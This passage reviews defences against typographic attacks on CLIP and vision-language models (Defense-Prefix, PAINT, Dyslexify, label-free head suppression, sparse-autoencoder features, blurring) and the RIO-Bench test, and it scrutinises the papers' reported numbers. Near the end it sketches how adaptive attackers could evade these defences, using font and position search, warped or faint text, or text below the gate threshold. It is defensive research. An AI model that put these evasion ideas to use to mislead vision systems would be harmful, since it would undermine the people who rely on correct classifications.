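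Azuma and Matsui also tried the prefix with VQGAN, an image generator that often draws the letters of its prompt. In their examples, prompts with the prefix produced pictures of peas, corn and flowers that contained nonsense strings instead of those words. The "forget to spell" projection left similar traces of writing, so both methods seem to weaken the link to a particular spelling more than the link to text in general.

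### Averaging old and new weights

PAINT (short for Patching with Interpolation) changes the image encoder itself, so its effect doesn't depend on a prompt. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues developed it as a general way to improve CLIP at one task without making it worse at others. They first fine-tune the image encoder on the task, meaning that they continue its training on the new data. The text encoder stays fixed, so the model still accepts any class names. If $\theta_{\text{old}}$ are the weights before fine-tuning and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ the weights after it, the patched weights are

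$$\theta_{\text{patch}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ ranges from 0 (the old model) to 1 (the fine-tuned one). The researchers try values in steps of 0.05 and measure accuracy on held-out pictures from the new task and from a task they want to preserve, usually ImageNet. They keep the value with the highest average accuracy on the two tasks.

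Here are results for ViT-B/32 after fine-tuning on photographs of car models.

| $\alpha$ | ImageNet | Cars | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.4% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| 0.5 | 62.0% | 75.8% | 68.9% |
| 0.65 | 60.6% | 78.0% | 69.3% |
| 1 | 55.2% | 79.2% | 67.2% |

The patched model halfway between the two models has 83% of the gain on cars but only 17% of the loss on ImageNet. These are test results, but if the held-out pictures gave the same numbers, the rule would choose 0.65.

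Averaging the weights seems to work here because both sets share most of their training history. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one, since a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Fine-tuning also changes large models less, which may be why PAINT works better on them. Stopping the fine-tuning early or penalizing large changes to the weights gives about the same trade-off between the two tasks, but averaging lets one try many values of $\alpha$ after a single training run.

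### PAINT against misleading labels

To make CLIP harder to mislead with written words, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on SUN397, a collection of pictures of 397 kinds of scene, after using software to write the name of a wrong scene on each picture. The ViT-L/14 model's accuracy on their 110 photographs of objects with handwritten sticky notes rose by 41 percentage points, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point.

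The gain is too large to be chance, even with so few photographs. None of the objects or words in the test was a class in SUN397, and handwriting looks quite different from computer fonts, so the model learned something more general than a list of words to ignore.

The small loss on ImageNet is a weaker guide to other tasks, because ImageNet accuracy is one of the two numbers used to choose $\alpha$. Azuma and Matsui made their own PAINT version of ViT-B/32, using attacked ImageNet-100 pictures and an $\alpha$ of 0.35, and tested it on plain pictures from all ten datasets. Its accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on ImageNet, the source of its training pictures, but by 3.4 on cars, 3.6 on food and 4.8 on satellite images. The average loss was 1.9 points, compared with 0.6 for the prefix.

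This version beat Defense-Prefix on words added by software (49.9% against 44.2%) but did worse on real labels (55.0% against 64.5%). Azuma and Matsui conclude that the prefix is more robust to changes in the appearance of the text. They may be right, but most of the gap on real labels again comes from the Disentangling photographs. The gap is 4.4 points on RTA-100 and six pictures on the PAINT photographs.

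It is also unclear how much training their PAINT model received. They report both three passes through the data and 2,400 steps of 16 pictures, but three passes through ImageNet-100 would cover about 384,000 pictures, ten times as many as 2,400 steps would. If the step count is right, the model saw only 38,400 pictures, compared with 256,000 in the original recipe. The shorter training could help explain why it gained only 8 points on the photographs where Ilharco and colleagues' model gained 41, although that model was also larger and had only two answers to choose from.

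A patch against misleading words might also affect useful reading. In a separate experiment, Ilharco and colleagues used PAINT to improve CLIP's reading of house numbers. Training ViT-L/14 on half of the ten digits raised its accuracy on the other half from 72.8% to 88.9%. PAINT can therefore strengthen reading as well as weaken it, and applying both patches to one model would test whether they undo each other.

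A patched image encoder, unlike a learned prefix, can be used in a vision-language model, but it may not make that model resist misleading words. *SCAM* trained a version of LLaVA with an encoder that, tested by itself, lost 25% of its accuracy to such words, compared with 65% for OpenAI's. The new LLaVA still did no better on the paper's attacked photographs, though the experiment covered only one small language model and two encoders, and the training settings weren't tuned. When Liu and colleagues suppressed text-reading heads in the encoders of several vision-language models, the models did give better answers about attacked pictures. An encoder patched with PAINT might improve a model's answers or make no difference.

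### Labels, computation and upkeep

Both methods need photographs with known class names, because their losses depend on the correct class. Software can add the misleading words to these photographs, so the training pictures don't need real sticky notes in them. PAINT also needs labelled pictures held back from training to choose $\alpha$, including some from a task on which the model should stay accurate. The attack experiment used 17,865 pictures from SUN397 for training and 1,985 for choosing $\alpha$.

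Hufe and colleagues criticize earlier defences for requiring gradient-based training and a lot of computation. This seems too harsh on Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui trained on a single V100 graphics processor. They made ten passes through ImageNet-100, which amount to about 1.3 million pairs of pictures. PAINT uses fewer pictures, but it has to compute gradients for the image encoder and update the whole encoder, while training the prefix requires neither. PAINT's 2,000 steps of 128 pictures are still a very small amount of training compared with the billions of samples in a full training run.

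PAINT requires anyone with stored image embeddings to recompute them all with the patched encoder, whereas adding the prefix only requires new embeddings for the class names. Neither method makes classification noticeably slower afterwards.

### Training with preferred and rejected captions

Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization*, adapted a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. For a picture with a misleading word added, the preferred caption named the object and the rejected one named the written word. They trained the model to favor the preferred caption more than a frozen copy of the original CLIP does.

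If the text encoder is fixed, this depends only on how the image embedding moves. Let $u_{\text{old}}$ and $u_{\text{new}}$ be the picture's embeddings in the original and trained models, and let $v_{\text{object}}$ and $v_{\text{word}}$ be the embeddings of the two captions. In the version called direct preference optimization, the loss is

$$L=\log\left(1+e^{-\beta h}\right),\qquad h=\frac{(u_{\text{new}}-u_{\text{old}})\cdot(v_{\text{object}}-v_{\text{word}})}{\tau}$$

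where $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. Suppose the labelled apple first scores 0.26 with the apple caption and 0.30 with the iPod caption, and training changes these scores to 0.29 and 0.27. The apple has gone from 0.04 behind to 0.02 ahead, so with a temperature of 0.01, $h$ is 6. If $\beta$ is 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.002, and there is little pressure to move the embedding further. A second term keeps the model's answers on plain pictures close to the original ones, much like the identity loss in Defense-Prefix.

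Afzali and colleagues report that their models resist typographic attacks better than models trained with the standard contrastive method, and keep their accuracy on other tasks. They point out that this loss lowers the probability of the rejected caption faster than it raises that of the preferred one. The model may therefore learn mainly to move away from the written word rather than to ignore it.

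Defense-Prefix and PAINT could have the same problem, because the word on their attacked training pictures is always wrong. A model that avoids any class name it can read would do very well on the usual tests, where the written label is always wrong too. Testing with correct labels, like those Stanislav Fort pasted onto CIFAR-10 pictures, would detect this. A repaired model that ignores text should score about the same with and without those labels, while one that avoids the written word should do worse with them.

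## Switching off text-reading heads and features

Defense-Prefix and PAINT both require training on pictures with misleading words. Another method keeps all of CLIP's weights and sets the contributions of text-reading heads to zero while the model processes a picture. It requires no gradients, and anyone can undo it by switching the heads back on.

### Choosing heads one at a time

Hufe and colleagues call their version of this method Dyslexify. They first rank all the heads by how much of their attention goes to patches with text. They then test the heads in that order to decide how many to switch off and to check whether a head that attends to text also helps CLIP recognize objects. The tests use two versions of the ImageNet-100 training pictures, one plain and one with the name of a wrong class written on each picture.

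Let $C$ be the set of heads selected so far and $h$ the next head in the ranking. Write $\text{Acc}(C)$ for the model's accuracy with the heads in $C$ switched off. The decision depends on two numbers:

$$\Delta_{\text{attacked}}=\text{Acc}_{\text{attacked}}(C\cup\{h\})-\text{Acc}_{\text{attacked}}(C)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{plain}}=\text{Acc}_{\text{plain}}(\varnothing)-\text{Acc}_{\text{plain}}(C\cup\{h\})$$

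The first is the gain from adding this one head. The second is the total loss compared with the original model. For each head, the algorithm does the following:

1. Switch off $h$ along with the heads in $C$, and measure both accuracies.
2. If $\Delta_{\text{attacked}}$ is zero or negative, skip the head. After ten skips in a row, stop.
3. If $\Delta_{\text{plain}}$ is one percentage point or more, stop without adding the head.
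4. Otherwise, add the head to $C$ and go on to the next.

For example, suppose a model starts at 80.0% accuracy on plain pictures and 52.0% on attacked ones. Switching off the first head gives 79.9% and 58.0%, so the algorithm selects it. Switching off the second head as well lowers attacked accuracy to 57.8%, so the algorithm skips that head. Switching off the third instead gives 79.6% and 61.0%, so the algorithm selects it too. Adding the fourth would raise attacked accuracy to 63.0% but lower plain accuracy to 78.9%, so the search ends with two heads selected.

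This procedure is simple, but it may not find the best set of heads to switch off. It can skip heads that help only when switched off together, and it never returns to them. It also stops at the first head that does too much harm when switched off, even if switching off later heads would have been harmless.

### What Dyslexify gains and costs

The table shows accuracy before and after for five OpenCLIP models. The last column is the share of photographed words from IIIT5K that the model matched correctly to a short list.

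| Model | Heads switched off | RTA-100 | Attacked ImageNet-100 | Plain ImageNet-100 | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 56.3% → 68.3% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 74.4% → 75.0% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 54.4% → 71.0% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 53.1% → 68.3% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 83.7% → 83.4% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-g | 29 | 50.0% → 62.0% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 83.2% → 82.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
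| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.0% → 72.9% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 85.1% → 84.7% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

Accuracy rises by 12 to 17 points on RTA-100 and by 17 to 22 points on ImageNet-100 images with added words. The latter gain recovers 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost to those words.

Hufe and colleagues report that the method switches off at most 10.1% of a model's heads, the share they give for ViT-L (29 of 288). However, ViT-L has 384 heads (24 layers of 16), so the correct share seems to be 7.6%. Their totals for the other large models also seem to assume 12 heads per layer, as in ViT-B.

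The algorithm selected heads using ImageNet-100's classes, so results on other classes are a better test. On food photographs with misleading words, accuracy rose by 20 to 29 points. On aircraft it rose by 3 to 16 points, but these models have trouble telling aircraft apart even without added words. The loss on plain ImageNet-100 pictures was small, as expected, because the stopping rule limits it. On plain food and aircraft pictures, ViT-L lost 1.2 and 1.7 points, and no other model lost more than 1 point.

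The models lost 12 to 31 points of accuracy at reading photographed words, or 9 to 20 with a longer list of possible words. Hufe and colleagues accept this loss and recommend these models only where the danger from misleading text is greater than the benefit of reading.

Models with similar gains in robustness can lose very different amounts of reading ability. ViT-H gained 21 points on attacked ImageNet-100 and lost 12 points on reading, while ViT-B gained 20 and lost 31. The algorithm doesn't measure reading, so when it selects heads to switch off, it doesn't favor those that mislead CLIP without helping it read. One could add a reading test to the stopping rule and look for a set of heads with a better trade-off.

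On one H200 graphics processor, the search took about an hour for ViT-B and nearly seven hours for ViT-H. It used the whole ImageNet-100 training set, but a much smaller random sample gave nearly the same heads. Once the search is over, the defence doesn't slow the model down.

### Blurring the text first

In an appendix, Hufe and colleagues compare Dyslexify with a simpler defence, which uses a text detector to find the writing in each picture and blurs it before CLIP processes the picture.

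| Attacked ImageNet-100 | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H | ViT-g | ViT-bigG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.9% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 46.7% | 61.9% |
| Dyslexify | 66.8% | 72.2% | 75.3% | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| Blurring | 68.5% | 75.1% | 80.0% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| Both | 67.9% | 74.3% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 80.5% |

Blurring did better than Dyslexify for every model, by nearly 11 points for ViT-g. Blurring changed accuracy on plain pictures by at most 0.3 points. For four of the five models, using both defences was slightly worse than blurring alone. Once the letters are blurred, switching off the heads seems to do little except remove some information about objects.

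This is a serious problem for Dyslexify as a practical defence. The Dyslexify paper replies that blurring requires running a text detector on every picture and reveals nothing about how CLIP works. Understanding CLIP matters for research, but not to someone who just wants correct labels. The need for a detector is the more important objection, because a detector adds time and can fail.

The test also favors the detector, because software wrote the words in three common fonts (Times New Roman, Georgia and Arial). Handwriting on a crumpled note might be harder to find. The researchers don't report how well blurring works on the photographs with real labels, so we don't know whether it would keep its advantage there.

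### Skin lesions

Hufe and colleagues also tested Dyslexify on WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L adapted to photographs of skin lesions. They used software to add misleading diagnoses to the photographs, and selected heads using ISIC2019, where the model had to choose between "benign" and "malignant". They then tested the same heads on three other datasets, including BCN20k, which has eight diagnoses, and HAM10k, which has seven.

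| Dataset | No text | No text, heads off | Text added | Text added, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 70.9% |
| Melanoma | 84.1% | 84.4% | 62.1% | 81.4% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% | 32.5% | 19.7% | 26.5% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% | 40.2% | 19.5% | 24.4% |

The added text lowered accuracy by 12 to 23 points. (The paper's main text gives the largest drop as 22 points, but the table implies 22.6 on ISIC2019.) Switching off the heads recovered up to 19.3 points. It recovered the largest share of the loss on the Melanoma set (88%) and the smallest on HAM10k (31%).

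These results show that a specialized medical model can inherit CLIP's weakness, and that the same kind of repair works on it. They are less informative about the danger to patients, because the experiment doesn't address how a misleading diagnosis would get onto a photograph in a clinic, and a model that is correct about a third of the time on BCN20k and HAM10k wouldn't be safe to rely on anyway.

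Linear probes identified the added words more accurately in a related chest X-ray model than in the lesion model. The researchers suggest this is because X-rays often carry printed markers, such as an "R" for the right side. These markers can be useful, so switching off text-reading heads in an X-ray model might remove information it needs. The researchers did not test the defence on X-rays.

### Choosing heads without labels

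Dyslexify needs the correct class of each picture because it chooses heads by measuring accuracy. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu and colleagues use only unlabelled pictures to learn each head's features and give the head a Clarity Score, which is low when the images that activate its features have little in common. They suppress every head in the last fifth of the network that scores at least one standard deviation below the average for its layer.

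They also suppress each head differently, by moving all of the class token's attention onto the class token itself instead of setting the head's output to zero. This corresponds to $\alpha=1$ in the formula from Hufe and colleagues' attention experiment. The head still adds a transformed copy of what is already in the class token, which may disturb the later layers less than removing the head's output would.

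On RTA-100, the method raised accuracy by 10 to 22 points, depending on the model. The largest gain was on the Disentangling photographs, where ViT-H rose from 39.4% to 86.2%. After correction for multiple tests, 19 of the 20 gains across the five models and four attacked test sets remained statistically significant. The exception was ViT-L on the 110 PAINT photographs.

Suppressing any late heads might make CLIP less sensitive to text, so Liu and colleagues compared the chosen heads with 20 random sets of the same size for each model. On ImageNet-100 pictures with misleading words, the average effect of suppressing a random set ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9. Suppressing the chosen heads gained 12.8 to 23.3 points, and in every model it beat the best random set. This is good evidence that the choice of heads matters, although for ViT-bigG the best random set came within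 0.2 points.

Suppressing a few heads may give most of the benefit. In their earlier work with random directions, Liu and colleagues varied how many heads they suppressed in ViT-H and tested the model on RTA-100.

| Heads suppressed | Chose the object | Chose the written word | Plain ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 42.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 66.5% | 27.1% | 83.9% |
| 15 | 76.3% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
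| 24 | 75.9% | 14.0% | 83.2% |

Switching off four heads gave more than half of the improvement without lowering clean accuracy. Switching off 24 heads instead of 15 made CLIP choose the written word slightly less often, but didn't make it choose the object more often.

### Suppressing heads only when they are unusually active

*Label-Free Localization* claims in its abstract that the method lowers clean accuracy by at most 1%. This is true of the average over the five models, but ViT-bigG lost 3.3 points on the full ImageNet-100 test, and 2.9 on the half of the pictures that the researchers used to evaluate the next step. Selecting heads by text attribution lowered the same model's accuracy by only 0.7 points on the full test. So the larger drop seems to be because the Clarity Score selected some heads that ViT-bigG needs to recognize objects. For instance, a head could have a low Clarity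 Score because it responds to a texture shared by many unrelated things.

To reduce this cost, Liu and colleagues added a gate that decides for each picture whether to suppress each selected head. The idea is that a text-reading head contributes more to the class token when there is text to read. For head $i$ and picture $x$, they measure the size of this contribution:

$$\varphi_i(x)=\left\lVert\Big(\sum_t a_t\,v_t\Big)^{\top}W_i\right\rVert$$

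Here $a_t$ is the attention that the class token gives to token $t$, $v_t$ is the vector the head copies from it, and $W_i$ is the matrix that converts the head's output into its contribution to the class token. They also compute the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of this number over plain pictures. The gate is

$$g_i(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\dfrac{\varphi_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}>\theta\\[2mm]0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

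and the method suppresses the head only when the gate is 1. Suppose a head's contribution has a mean size of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on plain pictures, and $\theta=1$. The method then suppresses the head whenever its contribution exceeds 2.5. A labelled apple that produces 3.1 triggers the gate, and a plain apple that produces 2.2 doesn't.

The table shows the results for heads chosen by Clarity Score.

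| Model | RTA-100, no defence | RTA-100, always suppressed | RTA-100, gated | Change on plain pictures, always suppressed | Change on plain pictures, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 56.4% | 66.1% | 66.3% | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 54.6% | 66.2% | 64.7% | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | 53.4% | 75.2% | 71.7% | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| ViT-g/14 | 50.2% | 67.2% | 65.1% | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 60.9% | 74.7% | 70.6% | −3.3 | −0.4 |

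The gate reduces ViT-bigG's loss of accuracy on plain pictures from 3.3 points to 0.4, but lowers its accuracy on RTA-100 by about four points. It seems hardly worth using on the smaller models, which had lost little accuracy on plain pictures. On ViT-H, for example, it recovers 0.6 points on plain pictures and loses 3.5 on RTA-100.

The gated version is no longer label-free, because Liu and colleagues tried seven values of $\theta$ for each model and kept the one with the highest accuracy on a set of labelled, attacked pictures. How often plain pictures trigger the gate depends on $\theta$, although Liu and colleagues describe it as rare. If the sizes of a head's contributions followed a bell curve, about 40% of plain pictures would exceed the threshold of 0.25 they chose for ViT-g, and about 7% would exceed the 1.5 they chose for ViT-bigG.

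The gate also can't preserve CLIP's reading of text that someone might want it to read, such as a sign or a book title, because it suppresses the heads when they respond strongly to text. It leaves the heads on mostly for pictures without text.

A more precise defence would suppress a head's attention only to the patches that contain misleading text. Liu and colleagues tried this by looking for patches that point in a head's average text direction, but this defence didn't restore accuracy on attacked pictures. They explain that a head represents different words with different features, so the average direction matches none of them well.

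### Suppressing features

One can also leave all the heads on and remove the word after it has reached the class token. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, did this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of a ViT-B/32 model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a token $x$ as

$$x=\sum_j f_j(x)\,n_j+b+\varepsilon(x)$$

where $n_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $f_j(x)$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error. Each token has 768 numbers and the dictionary has 49,152 features. Setting $f_j(x)$ to zero removes that feature's term from the sum.

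Before using the features as a defence, Joseph and colleagues tested how precisely a single feature can change CLIP's answer. They set one feature to a high value and measured how the probabilities of 5,000 words changed. Raising the "dragon" feature shifted almost all the probability to "dragon", while other features spread it over hundreds of words or had little effect. Of 12,000 features they sampled from the last layer, 1,322 affected the answer strongly and fairly specifically. A similar share of ordinary neurons did the same, but the autoencoder has 64 times as many features as there are neurons, so it gives access to many more concepts.

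To find the features for text, they compared each feature's average activation on ImageNet-100 pictures with and without misleading words:

$$F=\left\{\,j:\ \text{mean}_{\text{attacked}}(f_j)>\text{mean}_{\text{plain}}(f_j)+\tau\,\right\}$$

They then added every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a feature already in $F$. This threshold excludes most chance similarities, since two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions rarely have a similarity above 0.1. With $\tau=1$, this gave 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary. Setting them to zero in the last layer lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

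| Test set | No defence | Features suppressed | Defense-Prefix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 66% | 72% | 73% | 73% |
| PAINT | 63% | 67% | 66% | 67% |
| Disentangling | 54% | 79% | 83% | 88% |

Joseph and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results. For feature suppression alone, they base this on a lead of one percentage point over Defense-Prefix on the PAINT set, or about one photograph out of 110. The two methods can be combined without adjusting either, because Defense-Prefix changes the captions and feature suppression changes the image. Together they got about nine more photographs right than Defense-Prefix alone on the Disentangling set, but did hardly any better on the other two sets.

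The 66% accuracy on RTA-100 without any defence is far above the 47.2% that Azuma and Matsui measured for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The two teams may have used different weights or different lists of possible answers, so it isn't safe to compare the figures directly.

The last layer may also not be the best place to suppress features. In a separate experiment, Joseph and colleagues used the same approach to stop hair color from affecting how CLIP classified faces as male or female. The lowest accuracy for any group of faces rose from 77.8% to 81.1% when they suppressed features in layer 7 or 8, and to 80.6% in layer 11. They tested the defense against misleading words only in the last layer, and they report a control with random features for the face experiment but not for that test.

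### The words remain in the patches

Dyslexify changes only what the heads add to the class token. The patch tokens still contain the letters. This doesn't matter for zero-shot classification, but Hufe and colleagues point out that LLaVA and some image generators also use the patch tokens, so a misleading word can still reach these models.

Some vision-language models use image encoders without a class token, so attention can't be moved to it. For these models, Liu and colleagues set the output of the selected heads to zero for every token. This stops those heads from copying text between patches, but it doesn't remove the information about letters that the token for a patch with lettering starts with.

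### Attacks designed to get past the defence

None of these tests use adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. Studies of attacks on neural networks normally include them, but Hufe and colleagues argue that they aren't feasible here because written words can't be adjusted in small steps by following a gradient.

This argument seems wrong. An attacker doesn't need gradients to try a few thousand combinations of word, font, size and position on the defended model and keep those that work. Goh and colleagues found their original attack words in much the same way. Many combinations would probably work, since the models still misclassify 21% to 33% of the attacked ImageNet-100 pictures with Dyslexify.

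In *Label-Free Localization*, Liu and colleagues list ways an attacker might try to avoid the suppressed heads, such as strongly warped letters, handwriting or very low contrast. Handwriting may be the least worrying, because the standard test sets already include handwritten sticky notes. An attacker could also look for text that CLIP reads with heads the defender left on. The gate may be another weakness, because faint or small text might mislead CLIP while keeping every selected head below its threshold.

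## How the defences compare, and whether they protect vision-language models

Most papers on these defences use different models and pictures, so their reported gains are hard to compare. In *Label-Free Localization*, Liu and colleagues tested three methods on the same five OpenCLIP models: Defense-Prefix, which puts a learned word in the prompt; Dyslexify, which switches off heads that attend to text; and their own method, which suppresses heads chosen by Clarity Score or text attribution. The table gives the average accuracy over the five models.

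| Defence | Plain ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Heads chosen by Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

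These results come from a preprint by Liu and colleagues, who tested both their own method and the two competing ones. No defence lowered average accuracy on plain pictures by more than one percentage point. Their method beat Dyslexify by about four or five points on RTA-100 and on the edited pictures, and by much more on the Disentangling photographs, but the two scored almost the same on PAINT.

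Dyslexify did better in Hufe and colleagues' own paper, where it averaged 68.5% on RTA-100, 70.7% on Disentangling and 72.2% on PAINT. Liu and colleagues point out that Hufe and colleagues used more data to choose the heads. With these figures, the lead of Liu and colleagues' method on RTA-100 shrinks to about two points, and Dyslexify is slightly ahead on PAINT.

### A column with two sets of photographs

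The scores in the Disentangling column don't seem to be based on the same set of photographs. Without a defence, ViT-bigG scored 42.5%, which matches 68 out of 160 but no whole number out of 180. With Defense-Prefix, ViT-H scored 67.2%, which matches 121 out of 180 but no whole number out of 160. The other scores also fit totals of 160 photographs for the undefended models and the new method, and 180 for Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify.

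In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu and colleagues tested the same undefended models and got an average of 51.3%. Their scores are consistent with a set of 180 photographs. If that set includes the 160, the five models were right in 97 of their 100 attempts on the other 20, so those 20 probably show the objects without a misleading word. The count would also fit, since 20 objects with eight words each give 160 labelled photographs.

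On the 160 photographs alone, Defense-Prefix would then average about 64% and Dyslexify about 60%. So the table probably understates the new method's lead on this set. It also overstates the older defences' gains. Compared with 51.3%, Defense-Prefix gained 16.5 points, not 22.2. The PAINT column has a similar but smaller mismatch, since its scores fit 110 photographs in some rows and 103 in others.

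### Rankings that change with the model and the test set

Hufe and colleagues compared Dyslexify with Defense-Prefix on ViT-L only.

| ViT-L | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54.4% | 50.6% | 61.8% |
| Defense-Prefix | 62.2% | 82.8% | 71.8% |
| Dyslexify | 71.0% | 60.6% | 76.4% |

Dyslexify scores higher on two of the three test sets, but Defense-Prefix leads by 22 points on the other. Defense-Prefix has the higher average if each test set counts equally (72.3% to 69.3%), while Dyslexify has the higher average if each photograph counts equally (70.0% to 65.9%). The second average seems more informative, because the Disentangling set is small and has only eight misleading words.

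On plain pictures, Defense-Prefix raised ViT-L's accuracy by 1.9 points on ImageNet-100, which supplied the prefix's training pictures, but lowered it by 3.4 points on aircraft. Hufe and colleagues suggest that the prefix learns something about ImageNet-100 as well as about misleading words. Dyslexify lowered accuracy on aircraft by 1.7 points.

The lead of the new method in *Label-Free Localization* also depends on the model. On ViT-L, neither version of the method had the highest score on any of the four attacked test sets. On ViT-H, both versions scored about 75% on RTA-100, while Dyslexify scored 66.1% and Defense-Prefix 63.5%. Defense-Prefix seems to work less well on the largest models. On the Disentangling photographs, it raised ViT-B/16's score from 52.2% to 84.4%, but ViT-bigG's only from 48.3% to 50.0%.

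The same method can produce quite different results on the same model. For Dyslexify on ViT-g, Hufe and colleagues report 62.0% on RTA-100 and 67.2% on Disentangling. Liu and colleagues report 67.0% and 75.6% in *Towards Robustness*, but 59.9% and 64.4% in *Label-Free Localization*. Their two papers give identical Dyslexify results for three of the other models. Neither paper explains the change for ViT-g, though the selected heads may depend on which pictures the search uses. A difference of a few points between two defences on one model is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The lead of about nine points on ViT-H is more convincing, especially since Liu and colleagues found it with both ways of choosing heads.

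The methods also take different amounts of computation to set up. On one H200 graphics processor, Hufe and colleagues needed about four hours to train Defense-Prefix for ViT-B and eleven for ViT-H, while Dyslexify's search took about one hour for ViT-B and seven for ViT-H. For ViT-L, the two methods took about the same time. On a smaller card with 24 GB of memory, Dyslexify ran on every model, but Defense-Prefix ran out of memory on models larger than ViT-L. Choosing heads with random directions took Liu and colleagues less than a minute per model on an A100, though they used far fewer pictures.

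### Defences missing from the table

We can't add the projections to the table without training a new one for each of the five OpenCLIP models, because Materzyńska and colleagues trained theirs for the embeddings of OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Comparing gains across models isn't a good substitute, because a model that makes more mistakes without a defence has more to gain. A rough comparison is possible on OpenAI's ViT-B/32, where the "forget to spell" projection gained 10.9 points on RTA-100 in Wang and colleagues' tests and Defense-Prefix gained 10.8 in Azuma and Matsui's.

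Filtering the training data is harder to compare with the other defences because it produces a new model, with no earlier version to measure the gain against. In Cao and colleagues' own test, misleading words lowered the text-free ViT-B/16's score by only 2 points, so filtering may well be the most effective of these defences. But they didn't test the model on photographs of real labels, and filtering requires training CLIP from scratch.

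Liu and colleagues left out Joseph and colleagues' feature suppression because of problems with code availability. They also left out the simple defence of detecting and blurring text. The second omission matters more to anyone choosing a defence, because blurring beat Dyslexify on all five models in Hufe and colleagues' test.

### What a vision-language model receives

All the results so far are for CLIP as a classifier, which uses only the final embedding. A vision-language model such as LLaVA mostly uses the patch tokens. A small network converts each token into a vector that the language model can process along with the words of the question.

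Dyslexify, the projections and Defense-Prefix all leave the patch tokens unchanged, so those tokens still carry information about the letters in the picture. A defence for a vision-language model has to change the patch tokens, the language model or the picture.

A successful defence for vision-language models must also preserve their ability to understand text, because people ask them to read menus, forms and road signs. *SCAM* found that larger language models made the LLaVA models both harder to mislead and better at understanding text, which suggests that a model can resist misleading text without becoming worse at reading.

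### RIO-Bench: reading for one question and ignoring text for another

*Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) introduced RIO-Bench, a test of both abilities. It uses photographs from TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures. The photographs came from Open Images, which also lists the objects in them, so the researchers could ask, for example, both what a sign says and which object is present in the same scene.

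They asked each kind of question with and without misleading text, which gives four tests:

- For a plain object question, the model chooses the object from four options.
- For an attacked object question, software adds the name of one of the three wrong options to the picture.
- For a plain reading question, the model answers in its own words, and gets full credit if at least three of ten people gave the same answer.
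- For an attacked reading question, software adds a phrase that fits the question but is wrong, such as "Go" when the right answer is "Stop".

Llama-3, a language model, wrote the misleading phrases for the reading questions. The software placed the added words away from existing text so that a person could still answer. The object attacks have three levels, based on how closely the written word is related to the right answer. At the hard level, the written word names a closely related kind of object.

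When a picture contained several objects, Waseda and colleagues took the one with the highest CLIP score as the right answer. This is a weakness because CLIP may favor an object whose name is printed in the picture, so reading the text could sometimes help with the plain object questions.

### How recent models do on RIO-Bench

Liu and colleagues used the object questions to test open models released in 2025. The attacked scores below are averages over the three levels, and the last column comes from a head-suppression experiment described later. Random guessing would score 25%.

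| Model | Plain | Attacked | Attacked, heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | – | 63.0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.9% | 70.1% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 83.7% | 65.0% | 66.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 58.2% | 58.5% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 92.0% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 93.7% | 44.3% | 46.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94.6% | 48.2% | 49.8% |

The misleading words lowered accuracy by 19 to 49 points. Gemma-3-12B chose the written word for about half of the attacked pictures, which accounts for nearly all of its mistakes. Closely related words lowered accuracy the most. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, scored 64% at the easy level and 50% at the hard one.

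Larger models weren't consistently harder to mislead, unlike in SCAM. The 14-billion-parameter InternVL did worse than the 8-billion one. The results might differ because SCAM uses unrelated words on real sticky notes and offers only two answers.

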